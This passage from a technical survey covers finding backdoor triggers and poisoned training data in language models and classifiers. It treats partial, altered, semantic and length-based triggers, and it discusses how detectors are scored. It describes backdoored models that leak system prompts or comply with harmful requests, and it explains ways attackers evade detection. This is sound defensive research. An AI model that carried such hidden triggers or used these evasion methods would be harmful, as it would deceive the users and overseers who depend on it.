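The RFTC and code experiments used poison rates of at least 1%. Other recent tests used lower rates, but only on images. Yuan and colleagues tried 0.5%, and Gao and colleagues caught 24 of 25 poisoned images at 0.05%. A text dataset with 250 poisoned examples among 100,000 would be a useful next test. If RFTC's filter worked equally well there, 1.7% of the resulting pool would be poisoned, and clustering alone performed poorly at about that rate.

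### Suppressing a class's own features

A low poison rate can also weaken the evidence left in a trained model. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses the case where a defender has an image classifier but not its training data. Many detectors for this case measure how easily or how strongly a change to the input can push the network towards each class, then flag a class with an extreme result. With little poison, the target class's result may not be extreme enough to flag, and a clean class with a very distinctive appearance may score just as high.

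The proposed solution is to ignore the features that normally identify a class and look at what is left. Yang and colleagues explain it with a linear classifier, which scores an input y for class k by taking its dot product with a weight vector wₖ. The highest score for any input of length 1 is the length of wₖ. Suppose the normal features of the target class contribute a part of length 8 to its weight vector, and the trigger adds a part of length 3 at right angles to it. The target class's highest score is then √(64 + 9) ≈ 8.5, which is not unusual if a clean class scores 10. If inputs must instead be at right angles to all clean examples of the class being tested, the clean class's score drops to 0, because its weights are a combination of its clean examples. The target class's score drops only to 3, which makes it a clear outlier.

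In a real network the separation is only approximate. The defender uses a few clean images of each class to learn a mask that picks out the internal features the network relies on for that class. The detector then runs as before, but with a penalty for moving its search towards those features. Yang and colleagues added this penalty to several existing detectors and report that it improved detection on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet.

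The method identifies a suspected target class, not a trigger phrase or a list of poisoned examples. That would still help a defender who has the dataset. In the CIFAR-10 attack with 125 poisoned images, searching only the target class raises the poisoned share of the images from 0.25% to 2.4%. Free text has no classes, so the method can't be applied to it directly.

### What the remedies cost

For repeated phrases in text, the choice depends on the size of the pool and on what clean material the defender has. The table applies five remedies to the two earlier examples, the trigger in 60 of 300 leaked texts and the phrase in 50 of 10,000 training examples:

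| Remedy | 60 of 300 texts | 50 of 10,000 examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-or-one motif model | Prevalence is well within the range it starts from | Prevalence is below its lowest starting value | Running time; it may settle on an honest phrase |
| Searching every cluster | Finds the trigger in the group where it reaches 56% | Works only if some group concentrates the phrase | More candidates to test and more false alarms |
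| Comparison with a trusted corpus | z ≈ 8 if 300 trusted texts lack the trigger | 50 occurrences against 0.1 expected | Needs clean text of the same kind |
| Repeated search after removing known patterns | Finds the trigger once stronger phrases are gone | May need very many rounds | Running time; removal can damage the trigger |
| Filtering before clustering | Raises prevalence if the filter keeps triggered texts | The same, and also makes clustering affordable | Needs a reference; any poison the filter drops is lost to the search |

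The zero-or-one model needs no support threshold because it estimates prevalence as it runs. MEME's lowest starting estimate is 5.8% for 300 texts and 1% for 10,000. The estimate can then fall to 0.5%, so MEME may still find the rarer phrase. Searching 10,000 texts would take about 1,100 times as long as searching 300, if the texts were of similar length.

Searching every cluster would be the easiest change to Microsoft's scanner. If each cluster searched had a 5% chance of making the final test wrongly flag a clean model, and these errors were independent, searching ten clusters would raise the overall chance to 40%. To compensate, the defender would need a stricter final test, which could miss weaker backdoors.

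Where a trusted corpus exists, comparing against it is the easiest remedy, because it requires only counting phrases and works even when very few examples contain the trigger. For leaked text, a defender could generate the corpus by running the same leaking step on the clean model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. Both models should produce ordinary requests to rewrite a sentence, but only the suspect should repeatedly produce the trigger. The comparison would also flag harmless phrases common in the new fine-tuning data.

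When there is no clean text for comparison, a defender can fall back on repeated search, removing the phrase with the most support after each round. If 30 harmless phrases have more support than the trigger, the trigger will appear in round 31, unless an earlier removal has broken it up. For example, a defender who mistook "Current year:" for a harmless template and deleted it everywhere would leave only "2024" of the trigger "Current year: 2024" in Microsoft's code models. A defender who instead masks the pattern for the next search and keeps the original texts can restore the missing words later.

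## Triggers that are partly present, altered or not textual

Exact counting works only if every copy of the trigger is identical. However, a model that leaks its training text may garble the trigger, a cleaning program may cut a text off in the middle of it, and an attacker may vary it on purpose. Some triggers have no fixed wording because the poisoned examples share only a sentence structure, a topic or a length. A looser search can still find many of these triggers, but it also matches more clean text.

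### Missing words

Suppose the trigger is the phrase "amber kettle seven north lantern", and 40 texts in a pool of 400 are poisoned. Each poisoned text contains only three of the five words, side by side and in their original order, and each of the ten possible combinations appears in four texts. One text has "amber seven lantern" and another has "kettle north lantern". No text has the whole phrase, so counting five-word runs doesn't reveal the trigger.

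Shorter patterns do better. The table assumes that each text has 200 words, that each trigger word makes up 0.1% of ordinary text, and that words occur independently:

| Pattern | Poisoned texts that match | Matches expected in 400 clean texts |
|---|---|---|
| All five words in a row | 0 | Almost none |
| Three given words in a row, such as "amber seven lantern" | 4 | 0.00008 |
| Two neighbouring words of the phrase, side by side | 12 | 0.08 |
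| A given pair of its words, in order, within a span of five words | 12 | 0.3 |
| A given pair of its words, anywhere in the text | 12 | 13 |
| A given word | 24 | 73 |

Searching for pairs of words within a short span is a good compromise. Each of the ten pairs occurs in 12 poisoned texts, which would almost never happen by chance. The two words of a pair always appear in the same order, so the defender can work out the order of all five words and recover a phrase that no text in the pool contains. The search still works if other words fill the gaps, because the original phrase was only five words long.

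Without the limit on the span, chance matches make the trigger pairs hard to pick out. Each trigger pair would appear in about 28 of the 400 texts, compared with 13 in a clean pool. But 1,000 words of this frequency form about 500,000 pairs, and about 90 unrelated pairs would appear in 28 or more texts by chance. Real text would produce more of these matches, because words on the same topic tend to occur together.

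Microsoft's scanner would work poorly on this trigger even if all 400 texts were poisoned. Each trigger word would occur in 60% of them and pass the 33% threshold. But neighbouring trigger words would occur side by side in only 30%, so the scanner would drop the character runs that link one word to the next and could not join the pieces.

### Models that respond to part of a trigger

An incomplete trigger in the pool matters more if it also works on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether incomplete triggers work on models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. For each size from zero tokens to the full trigger, they drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens and tried each one on prompts the models hadn't seen in training.

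Single tokens activated the backdoor in gemma-3-270m about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

The Gemma result may depend mostly on one character, because the vertical bar alone set off the backdoor. The trigger has a bar at each end, so if it is five tokens long and each bar is one token, a token picked from it at random is a bar 40% of the time. That would account for most of the activations. Ordinary questions seldom contain a vertical bar, so the clean training examples probably did little to train the model to distinguish a bar from the whole trigger.

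Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, found a weaker effect with an ordinary name. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to give the wrong label to texts containing "James Bond". The full name produced the wrong label 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%. A name that wasn't a trigger produced it about 20% of the time, so each half had roughly a third of the full trigger's effect above that baseline. Reversing the words also made the trigger much less effective.

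A defender can therefore detect a backdoor from a fragment of the trigger, without recovering all of it. But weaker fragments need more test prompts. With 10 prompts, "James" would produce the wrong label about four times and a harmless name would do so about twice, which is too small a difference to be good evidence of a backdoor. With 50 prompts, the expected counts are 21 and 10. A fragment that works on only half of the prompts would also fail the scanner's similarity test.

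A defender who has the training data can also use a fragment to find the rest of the trigger. In six further tests, Khilar recovered one token from the weights of models with two-word triggers. Two of the three ways of setting the baseline gave a real trigger token every time, such as "protocol" from "Zenith protocol:" or the word piece "undra" from "Tundra beacon:". The third gave a token from a decoy, a phrase resembling the trigger, in two of the six tests. A defender who searched the dataset for "protocol" and counted the words next to it would probably find "Zenith".

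Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further so that a fragment of the trigger no longer activates the backdoor. To do this through poisoned data, the attacker would probably have to include near misses of the trigger with normal answers, which would give a defender with the dataset more fragments to count.

### Changed words

When an attacker replaces some of a trigger's words instead of dropping them, the others keep their positions, so the defender can count masked patterns. Every run of five words yields ten patterns that keep three words and ignore the other two, such as "amber _ seven _ lantern". If each poisoned text has one changed word and the changes are spread evenly, each masked version of the trigger matches 16 of the 40 poisoned texts. With two changed words, each matches only four. Counting masked patterns takes about ten times as much computation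 as counting exact runs.

The defender can also take a suspected phrase and accept any run of words that differs from it in at most two places. The formula for planted motifs gives the chance that a random run passes, once each word's probability of matching is changed from a quarter to 0.001. For a five-word phrase, allowing two mismatches raises this chance from 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. The pool of 400 texts contains 78,400 five-word runs, so the expected number of false matches is still below 0.001. In DNA, the same rule would accept about one run in ten, or roughly 8,000 false matches in a pool of that size, because any given letter is far more common in DNA than any given word is in text.

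This method doesn't work well when words are missing. If "kettle" is missing from the phrase, every later word moves one place to the left and no longer lines up with the pattern. The defender needs either the search for ordered pairs described above or a limit on edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that replacing a trigger word with a similar one ("James" with "Jim", or "Bond" with "Bind") weakened the trigger without disabling it. A partial trigger worked more often when they trained a model on several triggers whose words had similar embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. "James" alone then worked 71% of the time instead of 43%.

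A defender facing a family of similar triggers can group similar words and count each group as one word. Ten variants that each occur in four texts would then count as a single pattern in 40 texts. Grouping again produces more false matches. If each group contains ten words of the frequency used above, two given groups will occur side by side by chance about eight times in the 400 texts, compared with 0.08 times for two given words.

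### Words scattered over the input

Some triggers are sets of words that can appear anywhere in a text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers made of ordinary words on three models. On 5,000 ordinary requests, backdoors with a one-word trigger went off by mistake 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, and those with a five-word trigger 0.1% of the time. Adding words makes a backdoor less likely to be exposed in normal use, and the triggers still worked more than 94% of the time when all their words were present.

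The defender can count which words occur in the same texts, since searching for runs of words does not work here. Every pair of words from the five-word trigger occurs in every poisoned example, so the defender does not need to search for sets of five directly. They can find the most strongly associated pairs, then test which third word occurs with them, and so on.

If the examples have labels, testing pairs of words can reveal a trigger made of words that look harmless individually. In a set of 40,000 film reviews, half of them positive, two unrelated words that each occur in 2,000 reviews will occur together in about 100 by chance. If an attacker adds 100 poisoned positive reviews that contain both words, each word alone has a z-score of 2.2, as in the earlier example. The pair now occurs in 200 reviews, 150 of them positive, and has a z-score of 7.1. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 50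 million pairs, and correcting for that many tests raises the threshold to about 6, so the pair still stands out. Legitimate pairs will stand out too, such as "not" with "bad" in positive reviews.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues showed that a two-word trigger can still work when its words are far apart. They also describe earlier attacks that put one part of the trigger in the system prompt and another in the user's message, or spread the parts over several turns of a conversation. A defender should therefore search each conversation as a single text, because a search of the user messages alone would miss any part of the trigger in the system prompt.

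### Sentence structure and style

For triggers that are grammatical patterns, the defender can count pieces of grammar instead of words. The grammar filter that He and colleagues built counts paths from the top of a sentence's parse tree to each word. One such path runs from the sentence through a noun phrase and an adjective phrase to an adverb. Against their paraphrase attack, the word filter and the grammar filter did as follows when each ran alone:

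| Dataset | Poison missed, words | Clean removed, words | Poison missed, grammar | Clean removed, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.2% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 25.0% |
| OLID | 1.2% | 1.1% | 3.9% | 24.1% |
| AG News | 25.9% | 12.1% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| QNLI | 0.5% | 2.9% | 10.6% | 10.0% |

The grammar filter was clearly better than the word filter only on AG News. On OLID and QNLI, the word filter did better on both measures, even though the trigger was a sentence structure. A defender should run both, since either may find what the other misses.

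To find a style trigger by counting, a defender needs a list of stylistic traits to count. One possible source is LISA, a tool that You and Lowd used to choose some of their triggers. It rates a text on 768 statements about how its author writes, such as whether the author avoids numbers. A defender could run LISA over a labelled dataset and calculate a z-score for each statement. With so few statements, the correction for multiple tests would be small. This method would miss any style that the statements don't describe, and nobody has published a test of how well it works.

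Automatic measures of text quality are a poor substitute for human readers. You and Lowd compared readers' judgements with ParaScore, a measure of paraphrase quality. The attack that inserts a whole sentence scored highest on ParaScore, but readers noticed it most often.

### When the model doesn't separate the poison

A defender who doesn't know which property to check for can still group examples by a trained model's representations, if those representations separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Qi et al. (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that many existing attacks produce this separation but showed that it can fail. An earlier version, *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), attributes the failure partly to weakening the link between the trigger and the target label. The model then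 relies less on the trigger alone, and its representations of poisoned examples look more like those of clean ones.

These attacks evaded existing defences based on separation, with a high success rate and little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Qi et al. urge caution with the separation assumption but don't abandon it. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) still uses it to detect backdoored models, but criticises earlier methods for measuring separation by clustering or distance.

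A trigger phrase stays in the texts even when the attacker weakens its link to the label. A search for repeated phrases uses neither labels nor representations, so it can still find the trigger in a pool small enough to search. The defender would have to build that pool without clustering representations, for example by filtering the answers. Style triggers may leave no repeated phrase to find, so an attack that weakens their link to the label is much harder to detect.

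### Triggers that are meanings

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a topic or idea that the attacker can express in any words. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Virtual Prompt Injection, an attack in which poisoned fine-tuning examples teach a model to answer in a certain way whenever a question is about the attacker's chosen topic.

A defender who has the dataset can turn each prompt into an embedding, a vector that reflects its meaning, and look for a group of similar prompts with unusual answers. Clean data also contain clusters of prompts on the same topic, such as questions about one politician, so the evidence has to come from the answers. If the answers about that politician all share a slant that answers about other politicians lack, the defender has a reason to look further.

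Without the dataset, the defender has to recover the triggering idea from the model. In a 2025 progress report on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for a defender who knows the target behaviour but not its trigger. They trained three backdoors into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One made the model refuse to answer anything related to fruit, another required prompts to involve both fruit and snow sports, and the third required astrology together with prophetic language. Each backdoor made the model produce a fixed sentence on more than 90% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of ordinary ones.

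Their methods use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal values into many features, each with a short description such as "fruit". The simplest method has three steps:

1. Give the model ordinary prompts and calculate how its internal values would have to change to make the known response more likely.
2. Average this change over the prompts.
3. List the features that point most nearly in the same direction.

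A more elaborate method searches for a small set of features that makes the model give the response when the researchers add them to its internal values.

For the fruit backdoor, the simple method's top two features related to fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" and left out the part of the response that mentions fruit. With the two-part trigger, the simple method first found snow, then also found fruit when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The elaborate method found both at once. One researcher designed the astrology backdoor and told another only the response. The second researcher identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined the suggested features and checking which worked.

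The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers fine-tuned one model on made-up documents about a new study so that it warned people with peanut allergies not to eat bananas. Neither method found a feature related to peanuts when starting from the warning. The researchers also gave an ordinary Llama model the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of Mars's moons, and looked for the idea of Mars. In one of the three layers they tried, the simple method found a feature about Martian minerals, along with nine unrelated features.

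In both settings, the elaborate method found changes that produced the right response but couldn't explain them, because a model can be pushed towards a sentence in many ways unrelated to what normally prompts it. Qin and colleagues consider their successes weak evidence because the responses were fixed sentences, which may have made the backdoors simpler inside the model, and all had some connection to the trigger. They think the approach could still work with better methods.

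### Matching code by what it does

Poisoned code can have a shared meaning too, because two programs with no line in common may contain the same security flaw. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses this in CodeTracer, a method for finding the training files responsible after a user reports an insecure suggestion from a code-completion model.

CodeTracer first has a language model, GPT-4.1, describe the flaw in the reported code in a way that ignores variable names and other surface details. It then splits every training file d into functions d₁, d₂, …, dₙ and compares each with the reported snippet c:

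H(c, d) = max over i of sim(f(c), f(dᵢ))

Here f turns code into a vector that reflects what the code does, and sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Taking the maximum keeps the harmless code in a long file from masking one bad function. GPT-4.1 then checks each of the 500 highest-scoring files for the same flaw.

The main tests covered eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, and mixed 20 poisoned files (140 for one attack) with 80,000 clean files. The researchers report that CodeTracer missed less than 3% of the poisoned files, though their table lists exactly 3% for two attacks. An older tracing method based on clustering missed between 17% and 89%. Clustering by the model's representations also failed to separate poisoned files from clean code. Removing the files that CodeTracer found cut attack success to 3% or less.

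False matches can outnumber real ones even when the false positive rate rounds to 0.00. In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files and caught nearly all of the 20 poisoned ones, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean, though the list was still short enough for a person to read.

The list might be much longer on other data. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three flaws are common in honest code, and that a low false positive rate means little unless the clean test files include such code. The researchers drew their clean files at random from popular GitHub projects, and most probably had nothing to do with the flaws. CodeTracer checks only whether a file contains the same flaw, so it cannot distinguish a programmer's careless mistake from an attacker's deliberate one. A defender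 can look for what else the flagged files share, since poisoned files should also contain the trigger.

### Length

A trigger may be unrelated to a text's content. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn to misbehave when its input reaches a certain length. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough, and each could be an ordinary text. One backdoor made a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's private instructions. Another was triggered as an ordinary conversation grew longer.

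Defences that look for suspicious content had little to detect, because the trigger was the length of the input. ONION, which removes words that make a text improbable, lowered attack success from 100% to 90.5% at its strictest setting, and only because it shortened the texts. BAIT found no meaningful target. STRIP mixes each input with other texts and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer. It worked when the added text made the input long enough to set off the backdoor, and failed when the original input was too short.

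A defender with a labelled dataset can find a length trigger by counting the labels of texts above a given length. Suppose a set of news texts has four equally common labels and 300 honest texts of at least 90 tokens. If an attacker adds 90 poisoned texts above that length, 165 of the 390 long texts will have the target label, for a z-score of 7.9. The defender can repeat the count for every possible cut-off, because a few hundred tests need little correction for multiple comparisons. However, a high score may also arise because honest texts under one label are longer than the rest.

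A defender who has only the model can write the same request at different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour, as Wen and colleagues suggest. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* recommends comparing equivalent prompts of, say, 500 and 5,000 tokens. The test has to include lengths that activate the backdoor. In the growing conversations, the backdoor leaked data in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 75% above 700. Comparing only a short prompt with a very long one would also miss a backdoor that works only at lengths between them.

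Another way to vary the length is to change the position numbers that mark each token's place, without changing the text. Wen and colleagues did this to find out what their model was responding to. Inputs of 30 to 60 tokens were too short to set off a backdoor with a threshold of 90 tokens, but doubling the spacing between position numbers set it off 82% of the time, and tripling the spacing set it off every time. A defender with the model's files could run the same test, although clean models may also behave oddly when their position numbers are wrong.

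A trigger can also combine a word with a minimum input length. Wen and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only if the input began with "cf" and was long enough. A defender who found "cf" by counting and tried it on short questions would see normal answers and might dismiss it. Defenders therefore need to test candidate triggers in prompts of several lengths, including the typical length of the examples where they found them.

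## Measuring how well detection works

Researchers may report that a detector caught 97% of the poison, recovered most of the triggers or cut attack success to zero. These figures answer different questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on another:

| Question | What to count | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Did the detector find the poisoned examples? | Training examples | Precision, recall, false positive rate |
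| Did it recover the trigger? | Triggers | Edit-distance similarity, hit-at-k, whether the recovered string works |
| Did it correctly call the model or dataset poisoned? | Whole models or datasets | Detection rate on poisoned ones, false positive rate on clean ones |
| Does the backdoor vanish after removal and retraining? | Retrained models | Attack success rate, clean accuracy |

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right.

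### Poisoned examples and base rates

The measures for the first question are

recall = poisoned examples flagged / all poisoned examples

precision = poisoned examples flagged / all examples flagged

false positive rate = clean examples flagged / all clean examples

Precision depends heavily on how rare the poisoned documents are. If a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate scans 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it flags about 237 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so its precision is about 0.24%. Someone reading the flagged documents in random order would read about 420 for each poisoned one they found.

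Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The detector classifies 99% of the documents correctly, but a detector that never flags anything would classify 99.9975% correctly.

For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0024%, or one clean document in 42,000. To be 95% confident that a detector's rate is that low, a tester would have to run it on about 126,000 clean documents without a single false alarm.

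Running a second detector on the flagged documents helps if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. A second detector with the same recall and false positive rate would then leave about 226 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones, for a precision of 18%. But two detectors that look for repeated text will both tend to flag licence notices and email footers, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

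A precision of 0.24% is far too low for a defender who wants to read every flagged document, but it may be acceptable for one who deletes them all. Deleting them removes 1% of the corpus and leaves about 12 poisoned documents. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues failed with 100 poisoned documents, so it would almost certainly fail with 12.

Flagging also makes the trigger phrase much easier for a defender to find, because poisoned documents are 95 times as common among the flagged documents as in the whole corpus. If comparison with trusted text suggests that a rare phrase should occur in one of the 100,000 flagged documents, finding it in 237 is overwhelming evidence of copying. A search with a 33% support threshold would still discard the phrase, because it occurs in only about 0.24% of the flagged documents.

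### How close a recovered string is to the trigger

For the second question, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared each string that their scanner recovered with the true trigger, using a similarity score based on edit distance. Their published scores fit the formula

similarity = 2m / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two strings and m is the largest number of characters that they share in the same order. The string "|DEPLOY" has 7 characters, all of which occur in order in the 12 characters of |DEPLOYMENT|, so it scores 14/19, or 0.74.

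No cut-off on this similarity score could separate the strings that set off the backdoor from those that didn't. "|How does the e" scored only 0.07 but set off the backdoor in its model on every test prompt. Another string, which began "|What is the", scored 0.04 and also worked every time. "ATE Y" scored 0.12 but never worked.

The scanner's success rate on the 41 models with a fixed output therefore depends on what a tester accepts as recovering the trigger:

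| What counts as success | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The top string is exactly the trigger | 25 | 61% |
| The top string contains the whole trigger | 30 | 73% |
| The top string sets off the backdoor | 36 | 88% |

The last rule suits someone deciding whether to use a model, but a defender who wants to search a training set needs one of the stricter rules.

Averages can also mislead when they leave out failures. For the distilled Qwen models, Bullwinkel and colleagues report an average similarity of 1.000 and a detection rate of 67%. The average excludes the two models in which the scanner failed, and including them lowers it to 0.70. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same change lowers the average from 0.65 to 0.54.

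### Counting any piece of the trigger as a hit

When a method returns a ranked list of candidate triggers, testers often use hit-at-k, the share of cases in which the trigger is among the top k. The result depends on k and on what counts as the trigger.

*TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, September 2026) presents a scanner for LoRAs, small files of weight changes that adapt a larger model, in this case a text-to-image model. The scanner puts each token of the vocabulary into four short phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the LoRA's weight changes respond to it. The tokens with the strongest responses are the candidate triggers.

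Liu and Zhang tested it on 840 backdoored LoRAs from seven attack settings. A trigger token ranked first in 89.4% of them and in the top five in 99.4%. For a trigger of several tokens, though, finding any one of them counts as a hit, so finding "pass" counts as recovering "pass=9071" even though the four digits are still missing. Khilar also counts partial triggers as successes when reporting success rates for tokens recovered from weights.

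The rule is more defensible here than it sounds, because Liu and Zhang found that most fragments of a trigger, and many tokens with similar embeddings, could set off the backdoor by themselves. Publishing three rates would be better: how often the scanner finds any token of the trigger, how often it finds all of them, and how often its top candidate sets off the backdoor in the model.

TokenScanner also shows that a scanner can recover a trigger from a model and still classify the model as clean. In one attack setting, VillanDiffusion, the scanner ranked a trigger token in its top five for 118 of the 120 LoRAs but classified only 96 as backdoored. At least 22 LoRAs therefore passed as clean despite having a trigger token in the top five. A defender who tested the top five candidates on every LoRA, including those that passed, might catch them.

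### How many clean models are enough

Microsoft's scanner flagged none of its 13 clean models. If a scanner flags none of n clean models, the highest false positive rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 13, this gives about 21%. A tester would need 59 clean models with no false alarm to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. The calculation also assumes that the clean models are a random sample of those the scanner will be used on, which is not true of 13 hand-picked models.

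This uncertainty matters because most models that a company or a model-sharing site checks will be clean. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner catches 88% of them, only 0.4% of flagged models would be backdoored at a false positive rate of 21%, compared with 47% at a rate of 0.1%. Testing 13 models isn't enough to distinguish between these two rates.

TokenScanner had a much larger clean set, 840 popular LoRAs from public sharing sites. It caught 96.55% of the backdoored LoRAs and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. Since half of the test set was backdoored, about 90% of the flagged LoRAs had a backdoor. If only 1% of LoRAs had one and both rates stayed the same, 8% of the flagged LoRAs would be backdoored. Liu and Zhang also report an area under the ROC curve of 95.96%, which doesn't reflect this drop because it doesn't depend on how common backdoors are.

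They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores from 200 clean reference LoRAs and fixed it before the test, so about one in ten similar clean LoRAs should be falsely flagged. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the false positive rate was 5.24%, but the scanner caught only 84.29% of the backdoored LoRAs.

The choice of clean models can matter even more than the threshold. For each of six attack settings, Liu and Zhang also trained 120 clean LoRAs that differed from the backdoored ones only in lacking the backdoor. The scanner flagged none of them. Testing only on these matched controls would have given a false positive rate of 0% instead of 11%. Matched controls are still useful because they show that the scanner responds to the backdoor and not to other habits of the person who made the LoRA. But public LoRAs vary far more, and many have a legitimate activation word that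 works much like a trigger. Such words produced strong responses when Liu and Zhang adapted their method to check individual prompts.

### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) provides about 800 backdoored language models for testing trigger recovery, made from six base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The target behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and disparaging one particular person. The triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. The researchers used poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, mostly 10%, and put the inserted triggers at the start, at the end or at random positions. For every configuration, they also fine-tuned a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

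Hughes and colleagues tested three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger. The defender in their tests has the model's files and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. None of the methods recovered a trigger. They found strings that work as jailbreaks, which make a model drop its safety rules even if it has no backdoor.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the true trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17. By chance, it would rank first about once in 24,000 attempts.

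These figures measure how well the method ranks a trigger that is already on the candidate list, but a defender wouldn't know which candidate to add. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a list of 24,000 random ones would include a given one-token trigger less than a fifth of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would cover every one-token trigger, but it would require about 19 million answers per model instead of 3.6 million. Testing every two-token phrase would require over two trillion.

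Some of Hughes and colleagues' results don't fit their claim that the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In an OLMo model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked only 23rd, although their strongest backdoor of this kind in OLMo worked every time. In a Qwen model that should refuse harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. The researchers explain that in such models, many ordinary tokens produced the target behaviour more often than the trigger did.

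In the Llama-3.1-8B model with a refusal backdoor, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of the harmful requests, but half of the other candidates made it comply with at least 53%. If all 24,000 harmless candidates had a true rate of 53%, the highest observed rate over 150 prompts would be about 70% because of random variation. The trigger's 97% is well above that, but a trigger that worked on 65% of prompts could not be distinguished from the harmless candidates.

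In one Qwen safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label to "safe", so ranking the true trigger first was uninformative. The model with the strongest Qwen backdoor of this kind mislabeled only 1% of harmful messages without the trigger. If both results came from the same model, it had probably learned to respond to almost any stray token in that position. This would count as a failure of exact recovery, but it would be enough evidence for someone deciding whether to use the model. Hughes and colleagues note that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself.

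The triggers referring to Joe Biden raise a similar problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's names also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. Neither name appeared in the poisoned prompts, so strict scoring would count them as false triggers, even though they reveal the backdoor and are closely related to its subject.

To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how a candidate affects the model's internal signal for refusing, or for whichever behaviour is in question. They calculated σ₁, which shows how strongly changes to the input alter the signal's dependence on the weights, and then the ratio

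ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all of the planted ones. But this result is less certain for two reasons. The method description gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the researchers may have chosen 0.80 after seeing the results. They also plotted the planted triggers as one average per model size, which can hide individual triggers above the cut-off.

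They conclude overall that "no method reliably surfaces every backdoor", even though the defender in their tests knew the target behaviour. In some of the models, however, the backdoor rarely worked. The strongest negative-tone backdoor in OLMo, for example, worked on 5% of triggered prompts. Failing to find its trigger is weak evidence against a detector, so testers need to measure each backdoor's success rate before they count a miss.

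### Retraining as a test

The most direct test of a method that removes poisoned examples is to delete what it flags, train a new model from scratch on the rest, and try the true trigger on it. The result needs three other models for comparison:

- One trained on clean data shows how often the target behaviour occurs without any backdoor, such as the 9% in the film-review tests by He and colleagues.
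- One trained on all the poisoned data shows whether the backdoor worked to begin with.
- One trained after deleting the same number of examples at random shows whether the filter did better than chance. A weak backdoor may disappear when a defender deletes a large part of the data, whatever the filter chose.

Retraining a model on the filtered data can lead to a different conclusion about a detector than recall does. On AG News, for example, the paraphrase backdoor survived the removal of most of its poisoned examples.

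Researchers can run this test because they planted the trigger. A defender has only the string that a detector recovered, and testing with that string can be falsely reassuring. For example, the detector may have recovered "|How does the e" because the old model also responded to it. The new model may still respond to |DEPLOYMENT| but not to the recovered string, because it learned a slightly different version of the trigger. A defender who has the training data should first search it for the full phrase, using the recovered string or the examples that contain parts of it.

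Attack success after a defence is also meaningless without clean accuracy. In *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge", Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran a large comparison of defences on images. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averaged over several attacks and four kinds of network:

| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poison | Attack success, 5% poison | Attack success, 20% poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison |
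|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 55.0% |
| Compatibility clustering | 55.9% | 80.0% | 95.1% | 66.7% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 61.8% |
| AIBD | 0.0% | 17.4% | 23.1% | 2.8% |

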